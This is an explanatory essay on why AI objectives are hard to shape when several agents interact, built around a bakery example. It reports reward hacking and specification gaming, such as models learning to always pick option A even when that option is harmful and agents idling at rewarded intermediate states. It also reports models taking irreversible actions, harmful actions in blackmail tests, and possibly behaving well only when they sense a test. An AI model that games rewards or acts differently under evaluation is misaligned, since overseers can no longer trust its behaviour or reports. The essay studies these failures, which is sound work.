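# Why AI utilities are hard to shape when several agents interact: misspecified objectives and divergent goals

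## What does it mean to shape an AI's utility, and where can it go wrong?

Shaping an AI's utility means changing what it does by changing what it earns reward for, what its developers train it towards, what its users tell it or what it gets paid. "Utility" is a term from economics and decision theory for a number that ranks outcomes. These numbers are hard to get right for one system working alone, and harder when systems built by different companies for different customers bid against each other, share a road or draw on the same resource. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reported that groups of AI agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders, while developers still built and tested their systems in isolation.

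A trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers gave it. Agents with different goals may also fail to work together, or may pull each other away from what their owners want.

### Utility, reward, policy and principal

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and is indifferent between outcomes with equal numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

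Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to order its flour, and the agent's utilities are 0 for no flour, 4 for flour that arrives a day late and 10 for flour that arrives on time. A slow mill always delivers a day late. A fast mill delivers on time half the time and otherwise doesn't deliver. Ordering from the fast mill has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and ordering from the slow mill has 4, so the agent orders from the fast mill. Doubling all the utilities and adding 5 gives 5, 13 and 25. The expected utilities are then 15 for the fast mill and 13 for the slow one, so the agent makes the same choice.

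This holds for any positive multiplier and any constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 changes the number but not the temperature. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also stay the same. In both versions, late flour is 40% of the way from no flour to on-time flour, so the agent is indifferent between late flour and a gamble with a 40% chance of on-time flour and a 60% chance of none.

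The underlying theory dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. It must be indifferent between a middling gamble and some mixture of a better and a worse one. Mixing the same third gamble equally into two others must not reverse its preference between them. If the agent's preferences meet these conditions, a utility function represents them, and any other function that does so is a rescaled or shifted version of it. An agent whose choices are circular has no utility function in this sense. Because the scale is arbitrary, different agents' utilities share no common unit, so adding a 10 for the bakery's agent to a 10 for the mill's agent requires a further assumption.

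Reward, by contrast, is a number that a training procedure computes from a system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the procedure adjusts the system so that behaviour with higher reward becomes more likely. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The bakery puts this policy to work. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training is over, the system's behaviour no longer depends on the objective used to train it. If the bakery then rewrites its reward function, the agent will behave the same way until somebody trains it again.

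The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for, here the bakery. Economists have long studied how a human agent's understanding or incentives can differ from the principal's, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Intended, specified, learned and inferred utility

The bakery's owner wants cheap, fresh flour that arrives before the ovens go on, from a mill that will still do business with her next year. These preferences are the *intended utility*. She has probably never written them all down, and she might not be able to.

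Her developer writes down "minimise cost" as a reward function that rises as the price per kilo falls. This is the *specified utility*, which could also be a written specification or a plain instruction.

Training can reward two different objectives equally. Suppose that in every training example the lowest price per kilo came with the largest order. A system that learned to look for the lowest price would earn the same reward as one that learned to place the largest order. The *learned objective* is whichever of these training produced. The two lead to different purchases only when a mill offers a lower price per kilo on a smaller order. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the system is rewarded for reaching a door and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the doors are a different color.

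Finally, the bakery's accountant goes through a year of the agent's orders, all large and cheap, and concludes that the agent minimises price. That is an *inferred utility*, one that an observer fits to behaviour. It fits every order, but so does "order as much as possible".

Terminology for these distinctions varies. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, distinguish three levels and have no separate term for the learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues have a term for each of the four levels, but their term for the learned objective applies only to systems that internally search for good options.

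| Term | In the bakery | Rudner and Toner | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended utility | Cheap, fresh, punctual flour from a mill on good terms | Ideal specification | Intended goal |
| Specified utility | Reward for a low price per kilo | Design specification | Base objective |
| Learned objective | Perhaps "place the largest order" | (none) | Mesa-objective |
| Inferred utility | "Minimises price", from a year of orders | Revealed specification (the observed behaviour itself) | Behavioural objective |

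The distinctions matter because the mismatches have different causes and remedies. If the agent buys stale flour very cheaply, the specified utility has left out something the owner cares about, which is *misspecification*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for the resulting behaviour, which satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat in a racing video game that never finished the race and repeatedly caught fire, because it earned the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour.

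If the agent places the largest order even when small sacks are cheaper, the problem is that training never included such a case. The reward was correct and would have given that order a lower score. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns an unintended goal from a correct training signal because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour throughout training. Adding a penalty for late delivery to the reward would fix part of the misspecification, but the agent may still place the largest order. The accountant's error differs from both problems because it does not change the agent, but leads the bakery to expect the wrong behaviour from it.

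### Is there a utility there to shape?

Shaping an agent's utility assumes that the agent has an objective, and it may not have one. Decision theorists disagree about whether even people's utility functions describe anything real. The view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychological realism holds that they correspond to something real, such as strength of desire, while the rival view treats them as merely a convenient way to represent preferences. An economist can predict what shoppers will buy without settling this question, but it matters to a designer who wants the agent's goal to carry over to situations that nobody has tried.

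Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show how uninformative a utility function can be. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimising. We can still write a utility function for the cap by assigning 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. This function fits the cap's behaviour perfectly but gives us no new predictions.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the best way to predict its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that taking this stance does not commit anyone to a view of what the thing really is. The stance is well grounded for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses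 about what drives a dog, so an observer can work out from its movements what it believes about food. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the drives and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

So the question has to be settled by experiment. A reasonable test is to fit a utility function to some of a model's choices and see whether it predicts the rest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar measure from 2024, which scores a system's goal-directedness by how well a posited utility function predicts its behaviour. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) go further and ask whether the network consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. For systems with no built-in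 planner, they treat this as an open question. Until experiments settle it, "learned objective" is best read as whatever the trained model pursues, to the extent that it pursues anything consistently.

### Two agents and the prisoner's dilemma

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies available to each, and each player's utility for every combination of strategies. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with its payoffs in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor.

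Two bakeries each have an AI agent that buys from the same mill, which has limited stock. Each agent can cooperate by ordering what its bakery needs or defect by hoarding. The first number in each cell is agent A's utility and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent B cooperates, agent A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. So both agents defect and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

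Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An agent that leaves mutual defection on its own drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can move from 3 to 5 by hoarding, and the lopsided outcomes are not equilibria because the exploited agent can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs (from highest to lowest, temptation, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and the exploited cooperator's payoff). The exact values matter when the same agents meet repeatedly. With these payoffs, two agents that took turns exploiting each other would alternate between 5 and 0 and average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 each would get by cooperating throughout.

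The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this reasoning to hold. Agent A can therefore be right to defect even if it is completely wrong about what B wants.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant did it, people would struggle to get a table.

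This literature often compares outcomes for a whole group by their *welfare*, which here means the average utility of the group's members. In the table, welfare is 3 when both agents cooperate, 2.5 when one exploits the other and 1 when both defect. The average makes sense only if the two agents' units are comparable. It also depends on whose utilities are included, because agents and principals may value the same outcome differently. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) therefore compute welfare separately for the agents and for the principals in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

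### The means of shaping, and how the obstacles compound

Designers can intervene in several ways. In reward design, they choose what training will reinforce, using either a formula or a model of human ratings. They can also write a specification of how the system should behave and train the model to follow it. A prompt gives the model instructions when it is used, without changing its trained parameters. Payments change what an agent gets from an outcome, through a fine, a bonus or a transfer from another agent. Rules of interaction determine which moves the agents can make, what they can see of each other and what happens when one of them breaks an agreement.

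Payments and rules are attractive when the agents belong to different owners, because nobody needs access to the internals of another company's model. But a payment changes an agent's behavior only to the extent that the agent's learned objective gives weight to what is being paid. An agent that has learned to place the largest order will keep placing it even if it is fined.

Even if each agent is shaped perfectly, their interaction can still produce a bad outcome. In the table above, both agents may serve their own bakeries perfectly, yet each bakery ends up with 1. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning agents with different people cannot prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

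To see the effect of an error in one agent, first suppose the mill fines any agent that hoards while the other restrains itself. When both hoard, the mill cannot tell who started it and fines neither. The fine lowers an agent's utility by 3, so the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because an agent that abandons it drops from 3 to 2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, but two agents that expect each other to cooperate have no reason to hoard. Both designers intend their agents to care about the fine, and both predict that each agent will get 3.

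Agent B has learned the objective its designer intended, but agent A's learned objective ignores the fine, so A still values the temptation payoff at 5 and defects whatever B does. B's best move now depends on what it believes about A. If B believes A shares its objective, it cooperates and gets 0. The agents' average utility is then 2.5 as measured by their own objectives, while their principals, who count the fine, average 1. Once B learns that A always defects, it defects too, and the agents and their principals all get 1.

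B's designer shaped her own agent correctly but misjudged A's goals, and so misjudged how B would respond to A. She can also misdiagnose the failure. If she looks only at B's record, she sees that B hoards flour, infers that it never learned to take the fine into account, and starts retraining it, even though B had learned correctly.

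## Why does a trained model pursue something other than the utility it was given?

Several kinds of training could have led agent A in the flour example to ignore the mill's fine. Its developer may have left fines out of the reward. She may have rewarded a useful step, such as obtaining a low quote, so generously that the agent keeps collecting quotes and rarely places a good order. The reward may have counted fines correctly, but no mill in the training examples charged one. Or she may have trained A alongside other buying agents and rewarded only the agent whose order went through.

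The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Some of it consists of proofs about very simple worlds, and most of the controlled experiments use small models.

### Goals that the reward leaves out

Almost no reward function includes everything its designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when such an omission does serious harm. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes. The principal's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point raising one means lowering another. The agent's reward depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world step by step, and its reward reaches or converges to the highest level that the resources allow.

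If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the reward includes, and earn a higher reward, so it would not have finished optimising. This happens even when the agent is indifferent to the omitted attribute, as long as it has a use for the resources.

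The minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the principal's utility falls below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, or closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the loss occurs regardless of which attributes the designer put in the reward and how the agent optimises it.

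To illustrate both conditions, suppose the principal's utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm and a + b = 10, but the reward is a alone.

| a (rewarded) | b (omitted) | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving from the second row to the last raises the reward by 11% but lowers utility by 4.5. Each further tenfold cut in b lowers utility by about another 2.3, without limit. If b could not fall below 1, utility would not fall below 2.20. If utility were simply a + b, it would stay at 10 however uneven the split, because each extra unit of a would make up for a lost unit of b.

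The logarithm matters because it gives diminishing returns, meaning that the more of something the principal has, the less she gains from another unit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that diminishing returns of this kind, together with some technical assumptions, satisfy the compactness condition. Many things people value seem to work this way, so the theorem is probably relevant in practice.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the reward.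 A designer who checked the results early would see an improvement and might reasonably conclude that the reward was fine.

The guaranteed loss disappears if the agent can hold every omitted attribute fixed, since any gain in reward is then a real gain. But it is hard to make an agent leave many things unchanged when nobody has listed them. The principal can also keep revising the reward to cover whatever she currently cares about most. This works in the model if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

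Real agents stop optimising at some point, so the theorem predicts the direction of the harm better than its size. In a market of agents, a developer can easily leave the other traders' goodwill out of the utility, as the bakery's developer did.

### Means rewarded as ends

A reward can include everything the principal wants and still fail because it also rewards the steps toward those things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, but vegetables are a *terminal* goal in the first, wanted for their own sake, and an *instrumental* goal in the second, a means to something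 else.

Marklund and colleagues show with a very small example that mixing up the two can produce the worst possible result, even though rewarding progress might be expected to lead an agent along the route a person would take.

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In each step the agent can stay or try to move on. Leaving the common state succeeds only with a small probability. From the instrumental state the agent can move straight to the goal, but after reaching the goal it returns to the common state. The principal wants the highest average reward per step.

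Suppose that M is 100 and that the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 instead of −1 to encourage progress. Under this reward, an agent that completes its rounds earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental state earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there, and the principal gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Any reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental state would have the same effect, so an error of 2 points is enough to keep the agent from pursuing a goal worth 100.

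The example is fragile because the agent can rarely reach the valuable state but can stay in the state just before it indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of the error as the weight that the specified reward gives to a state's *value* (the reward expected from there onwards) rather than to the reward in the state itself. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, the agent ends up staying in the state before the valuable one if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

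Designers sometimes introduce this error deliberately, because rewards for progress speed up learning (a later section covers this reward shaping). It can also arise by accident. One common way to learn a reward function is to have people compare two short clips of behaviour. An algorithm then fits the rewards that best explain their choices, on the assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip. But a person who prefers a clip because it ends in a promising position is also counting what will probably come next. The algorithm then wrongly assigns reward to the promising position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip covers a single step, and the data are plentiful and link all the states, the learned reward differs from value only by a constant. In the three-state example, this again leaves the agent parked. Longer clips yield a mixture of reward and value,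 which is still enough to cause the problem.

Marklund and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and the supply of reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has learned to value short periods of abstaining from a compulsion. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist gets more reward by prompting repeated short abstentions and never moving on to longer ones.

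The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. They show that a small mistake can be ruinous, but it is still unknown how often real tasks have the two dangerous features.

### An unintended goal from a correct reward

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right in every training example. The best-known demonstration involving a second agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) and predates today's language-model agents. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe its own past reward.

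During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, but it sometimes vanished partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone. The agent received no reward for following, although a secondary training objective made it predict where its partner was.

The researchers then swapped the partner for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert, collecting penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities and used them for something other than the intended task. Their definition requires that the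 model could do the intended task in the new situation with little extra tuning, and that its behaviour there fits some other goal. It does not require the model to represent that goal explicitly.

The unintended goal in this experiment was to follow another agent. The map, the spheres and the reward all stayed the same, and following the partner stopped leading the agent through the spheres in order only because the partner changed. A developer who releases an agent among new trading partners may therefore be putting it in an untested situation, even if its task is the same as in training.

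An agent can also create the new situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of the simulated worlds, then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. If several agents harvested the same trees, each agent's improvement would also change the others' surroundings.

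These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to demonstrate it, although the one with the spheres arose by accident.

A more recent experiment studies this question in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, then used reinforcement learning to train ten open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one version of the training data, the position of the correct answer varied. In the other, it was always option A. Every reward was correct in both versions, but in the second, a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by picking A.

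Many of the models learned to pick A when the correct answer was always in that position during training. On a test with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 67% after ordinary training and about 26% after the fixed-position training, roughly what guessing would give. After the fixed-position training, it chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models stayed accurate, so this training doesn't always teach the shortcut, but the Llama result suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model.

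Some of the models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still chose A. When a language model judged Qwen2.5-3B's responses, it found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice on 66% of the test questions, while a mechanical check of the final number found this on 19%. The pattern is fairly clear, but its measured frequency depends heavily on the method.

The habit of choosing option A also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. After the fixed-position training, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. An observer who had seen only the first arrangement would have inferred that the model preferred harm. Further training with shuffled answers helped only some models. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge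 questions afterwards in two of its three training runs.

The experiment tested a single artificial shortcut in models of at most 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. "Pick A" is also closer to a habit than to a goal such as following a partner. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning with an entirely correct reward can give a language model a disposition nobody intended, and that the training score does not reveal it.

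The obvious remedy is to train in situations where the intended goal and its alternatives require different actions. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained in short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept prioritizing shields over apples after the monsters had gone. Longer training episodes fixed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that automated methods for choosing training situations can also help. The equivalent for the agent with the spheres would be training with a wider range of partners, including bad ones. But a person or a procedure has to identify the relevant differences before the agent encounters them.

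The remedies have been tested less on agents that carry out long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on feedback may reward answers that look correct instead of work that is correct. This misspecification can combine with misgeneralisation. A small difference between the intended and learned objectives may influence many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed safeguard scores each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. The review notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step on its own, and does not show that such scoring would catch an agent that pursues the wrong objective throughout a long task.

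### When only the selected agent earns reward

Training several agents together can give them conflicting goals even when they have the same owner. In a common arrangement, several language models each propose an answer, a program called a router selects one, and only the selected answer earns a reward. The developer must then decide how much of that reward each model should learn from. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses a simple rule it calls winner-take-all, which gives the whole reward to the model whose answer was selected.

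In a two-agent example of the rule, the router selects agent 1's answer with a probability of 0.8 and agent 2's with a probability of 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is the system's expected reward with agent 1 minus its expected reward if agent 2 always answered.

| Who is correct | System's expected reward | Agent 1's expected reward | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
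| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still earns 0.8. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 does harm by interfering, but it earns 0 instead of a penalty. In each row, agent 1's reward exceeds its contribution by the amount it takes away from agent 2.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove a general version of this. Under winner-take-all, each training update pushes an agent towards a higher expected reward from being selected. The update that would most improve the system also accounts for the reward that the agent diverts from its competitors, and this effect is the entire difference between the two updates. Suppose agent 1 finds a more appealing way to phrase its answers, which raises the router's probability of selecting it from 0.8 to 0.9. When both agents are correct, agent 1's expected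 reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but the system's stays the same. When only agent 2 is correct, the system's expected reward drops from 0.2 to 0.1, at no loss to agent 1.

The owner intends a single utility, a correct answer from the system, but the training rule gives each agent a different one. The agents would still compete even if each learned its own objective perfectly.

The bias vanishes if the router's choice does not depend on what the answers contain, because an agent then cannot influence its chance of selection. Giving every agent the full shared reward also removes the bias, but each agent's updates then depend on random variation in the others' results. Ben-Gal and Tong propose subtracting from the shared reward an estimate that does not depend on the agent's own answer, such as what the system would have earned without that agent. On average, this updates each agent in the same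 direction as the shared reward would, and a good estimate reduces the noise.

The experiments only partly support the theory. In eight small simulations where Ben-Gal and Tong could compute every update exactly, winner-take-all always ended below shared reward. With copies of Llama-3.2-3B solving school mathematics problems, they predicted a measurable bias but could not distinguish it statistically from zero. In a larger training run with teams of nine agents, they used a router that selected at random, so winner-take-all had no bias. It had higher average accuracy than shared reward at all five learning rates because its updates were less noisy. A developer could therefore see winner-take-all work well in one system and reuse it in another where the router judges the answers and agents can gain by tailoring their answers to the router.

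### How closely models follow their written specifications

Developers now also train models on long documents that describe how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both documents are specified utilities that outsiders can read and check a model against. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, checked seven models against each document.

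The researchers split the documents into statements they could test one at a time, 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI. An automated auditing agent called Petri then held multi-turn conversations with each model, pressuring it to violate these statements. A separate search looked for simpler failures within a single reply. The researchers checked suspicious transcripts against the relevant document and compared the results with what the developer had published about the model.

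Newer models did much better. Sonnet 4 violated Anthropic's constitution in 15.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o violated the Model Spec in 11.7% of cases, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 out of 10. The two companies' rates are not directly comparable because the two documents have different requirements. The remaining failures clustered in a few areas. Models told to play a human character gave bad answers when users asked whether they were an AI, and models made up figures with false precision. Models acting as agents also took irreversible actions, which is the most worrying of these failures for an agent that places orders or moves money.

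The paper's evidence can't establish why the rates fell. Training on the documents may have worked, training may have improved in general, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. There is some reason to take the last possibility seriously, since models showed less awareness of being evaluated after Anthropic rewrote some of Petri's scenarios to make them more realistic. Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, in which models had taken harmful actions, but a broader search of simulated workplaces still found concerning behaviour.

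An auditor can learn more about a model's goals from a confirmed violation than from a clean record. A violation shows that the model does not consistently follow its specification. A clean record could come from a model that does, but it could equally come from one that behaves well only when a conversation resembles a test. Similarly, in Mishra and colleagues' training, a model could get full marks either by solving the problem or by picking A. To tell such possibilities apart, an auditor needs a situation in which they lead to different actions, like the one the anti-expert created for the agent with the spheres.

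Following one document also does not make two companies' models alike. Anthropic found that leading models sometimes give very different answers when two values conflict. And because the audit takes each document as given, a model could pass all 205 of Anthropic's tests even if the constitution left out something that Anthropic or its users care about.

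## Can an agent's goals be inferred from its behaviour, and what changes when others are present?

To infer a model's goals from its behaviour, an auditor needs both situations that reveal those goals and a theory of how goals turn into actions. Such a theory is unreliable even for a single agent. Some opposite goals produce the same actions in every possible situation, and a small mistake about how the agent decides can lead to a large mistake about what it wants. When several agents interact, each one's actions also depend on what it expects the others to do, so the same record of cooperation can come from generosity or from fear of retaliation.

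### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an observed policy and looks for a reward function that explains it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two uses of the inferred reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a skilled driver needs only a reward function that produces similar driving, even if it doesn't match the driver's goals. Someone who wants to know those goals needs the driver's actual reward function, which is much harder to infer.

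The observer first describes the agent's situation: the possible states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards. The observer then needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward function produces its policy. Most algorithms use one of three such models.

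The *optimality* model assumes that the agent always takes a best action. The *Boltzmann-rational* model assumes that it takes better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes close to always choosing the best action.

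In the flour example, the fast mill had an expected utility of 5 and the slow mill 4. A Boltzmann-rational agent orders from the fast mill 73% of the time if β = 1 and 88% of the time if β = 2. An observer who knows that β is 1 and sees the agent choose the fast mill 73% of the time can infer that the expected utilities differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

The third model, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that the agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of its choices. This entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and ln n when it is equally likely to take any of n actions. The agent may prefer a slightly worse mill today if that leaves it with more good options tomorrow. With α = 1, a later choice among ten equally good mills adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to its expected total of rewards and bonuses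 (before discounting).

### Opposite goals with the same behaviour

Some ambiguity about rewards does no harm. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, as with utilities. Neither does *potential shaping*, in which the observer assigns any number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route these additions cancel, except for the starting state's term, which the agent can't affect. The observer can also raise the reward for an on-time delivery and lower the reward for a failed one, as long as each action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of these three changes.

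If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, the agent's full policy determines the ranking but not the exact rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that one agent's behaviour fixes its rewards only up to an arbitrary choice of value for each state. Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can narrow down the possible rewards.

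Inferring goals is even harder when the observer does not know how the agent decides. An "anti-rational" agent always takes the action with the lowest expected utility. If its utilities are the negative of the bakery's, the fast mill is worth −5 and the slow mill −4, so it orders from the fast mill, just as the rational agent does. The same holds for every choice in every state, because negating the utilities makes the highest one the lowest. No behavioural test can therefore distinguish a rational agent maximising R from an anti-rational agent whose reward is −R.

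Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably distinguish the rational agent from the anti-rational one, because adding two minus signs to a description of the first gives a description of the second that is almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that this is a general obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. As Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise the result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, an observer cannot learn both the reward function and the behavioural model from one set of data by choosing the simplest combination of the two. Some information about how the agent decides has to come from another source.

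Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so we can reasonably expect the bakery's agent to be at least roughly competent at pursuing its goals. Its individual mistakes are harder to interpret. When the agent buys stale flour, it may not care about freshness, or it may care but be bad at predicting which flour will be stale. The orders look the same either way, but the first problem calls for a different reward and the second for better information about the mills.

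### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

Real agents never fit a behavioural model exactly, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to an error if an observer who uses it would still infer a reward function equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data from an agent that deviates from the model in that way. By their weaker standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies, and by their stronger standard, they must also rank all policies in the same order.

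| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None (it misses the ranking even without an error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of noise in which the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong α |

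A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred utilities. If the observer assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, she infers a gap of 0.5 between the mills instead of 1, but she halves every other gap too, so the ranking stays the same. The Boltzmann model also tolerates other kinds of noise, which is a good reason to prefer it to the optimality model.

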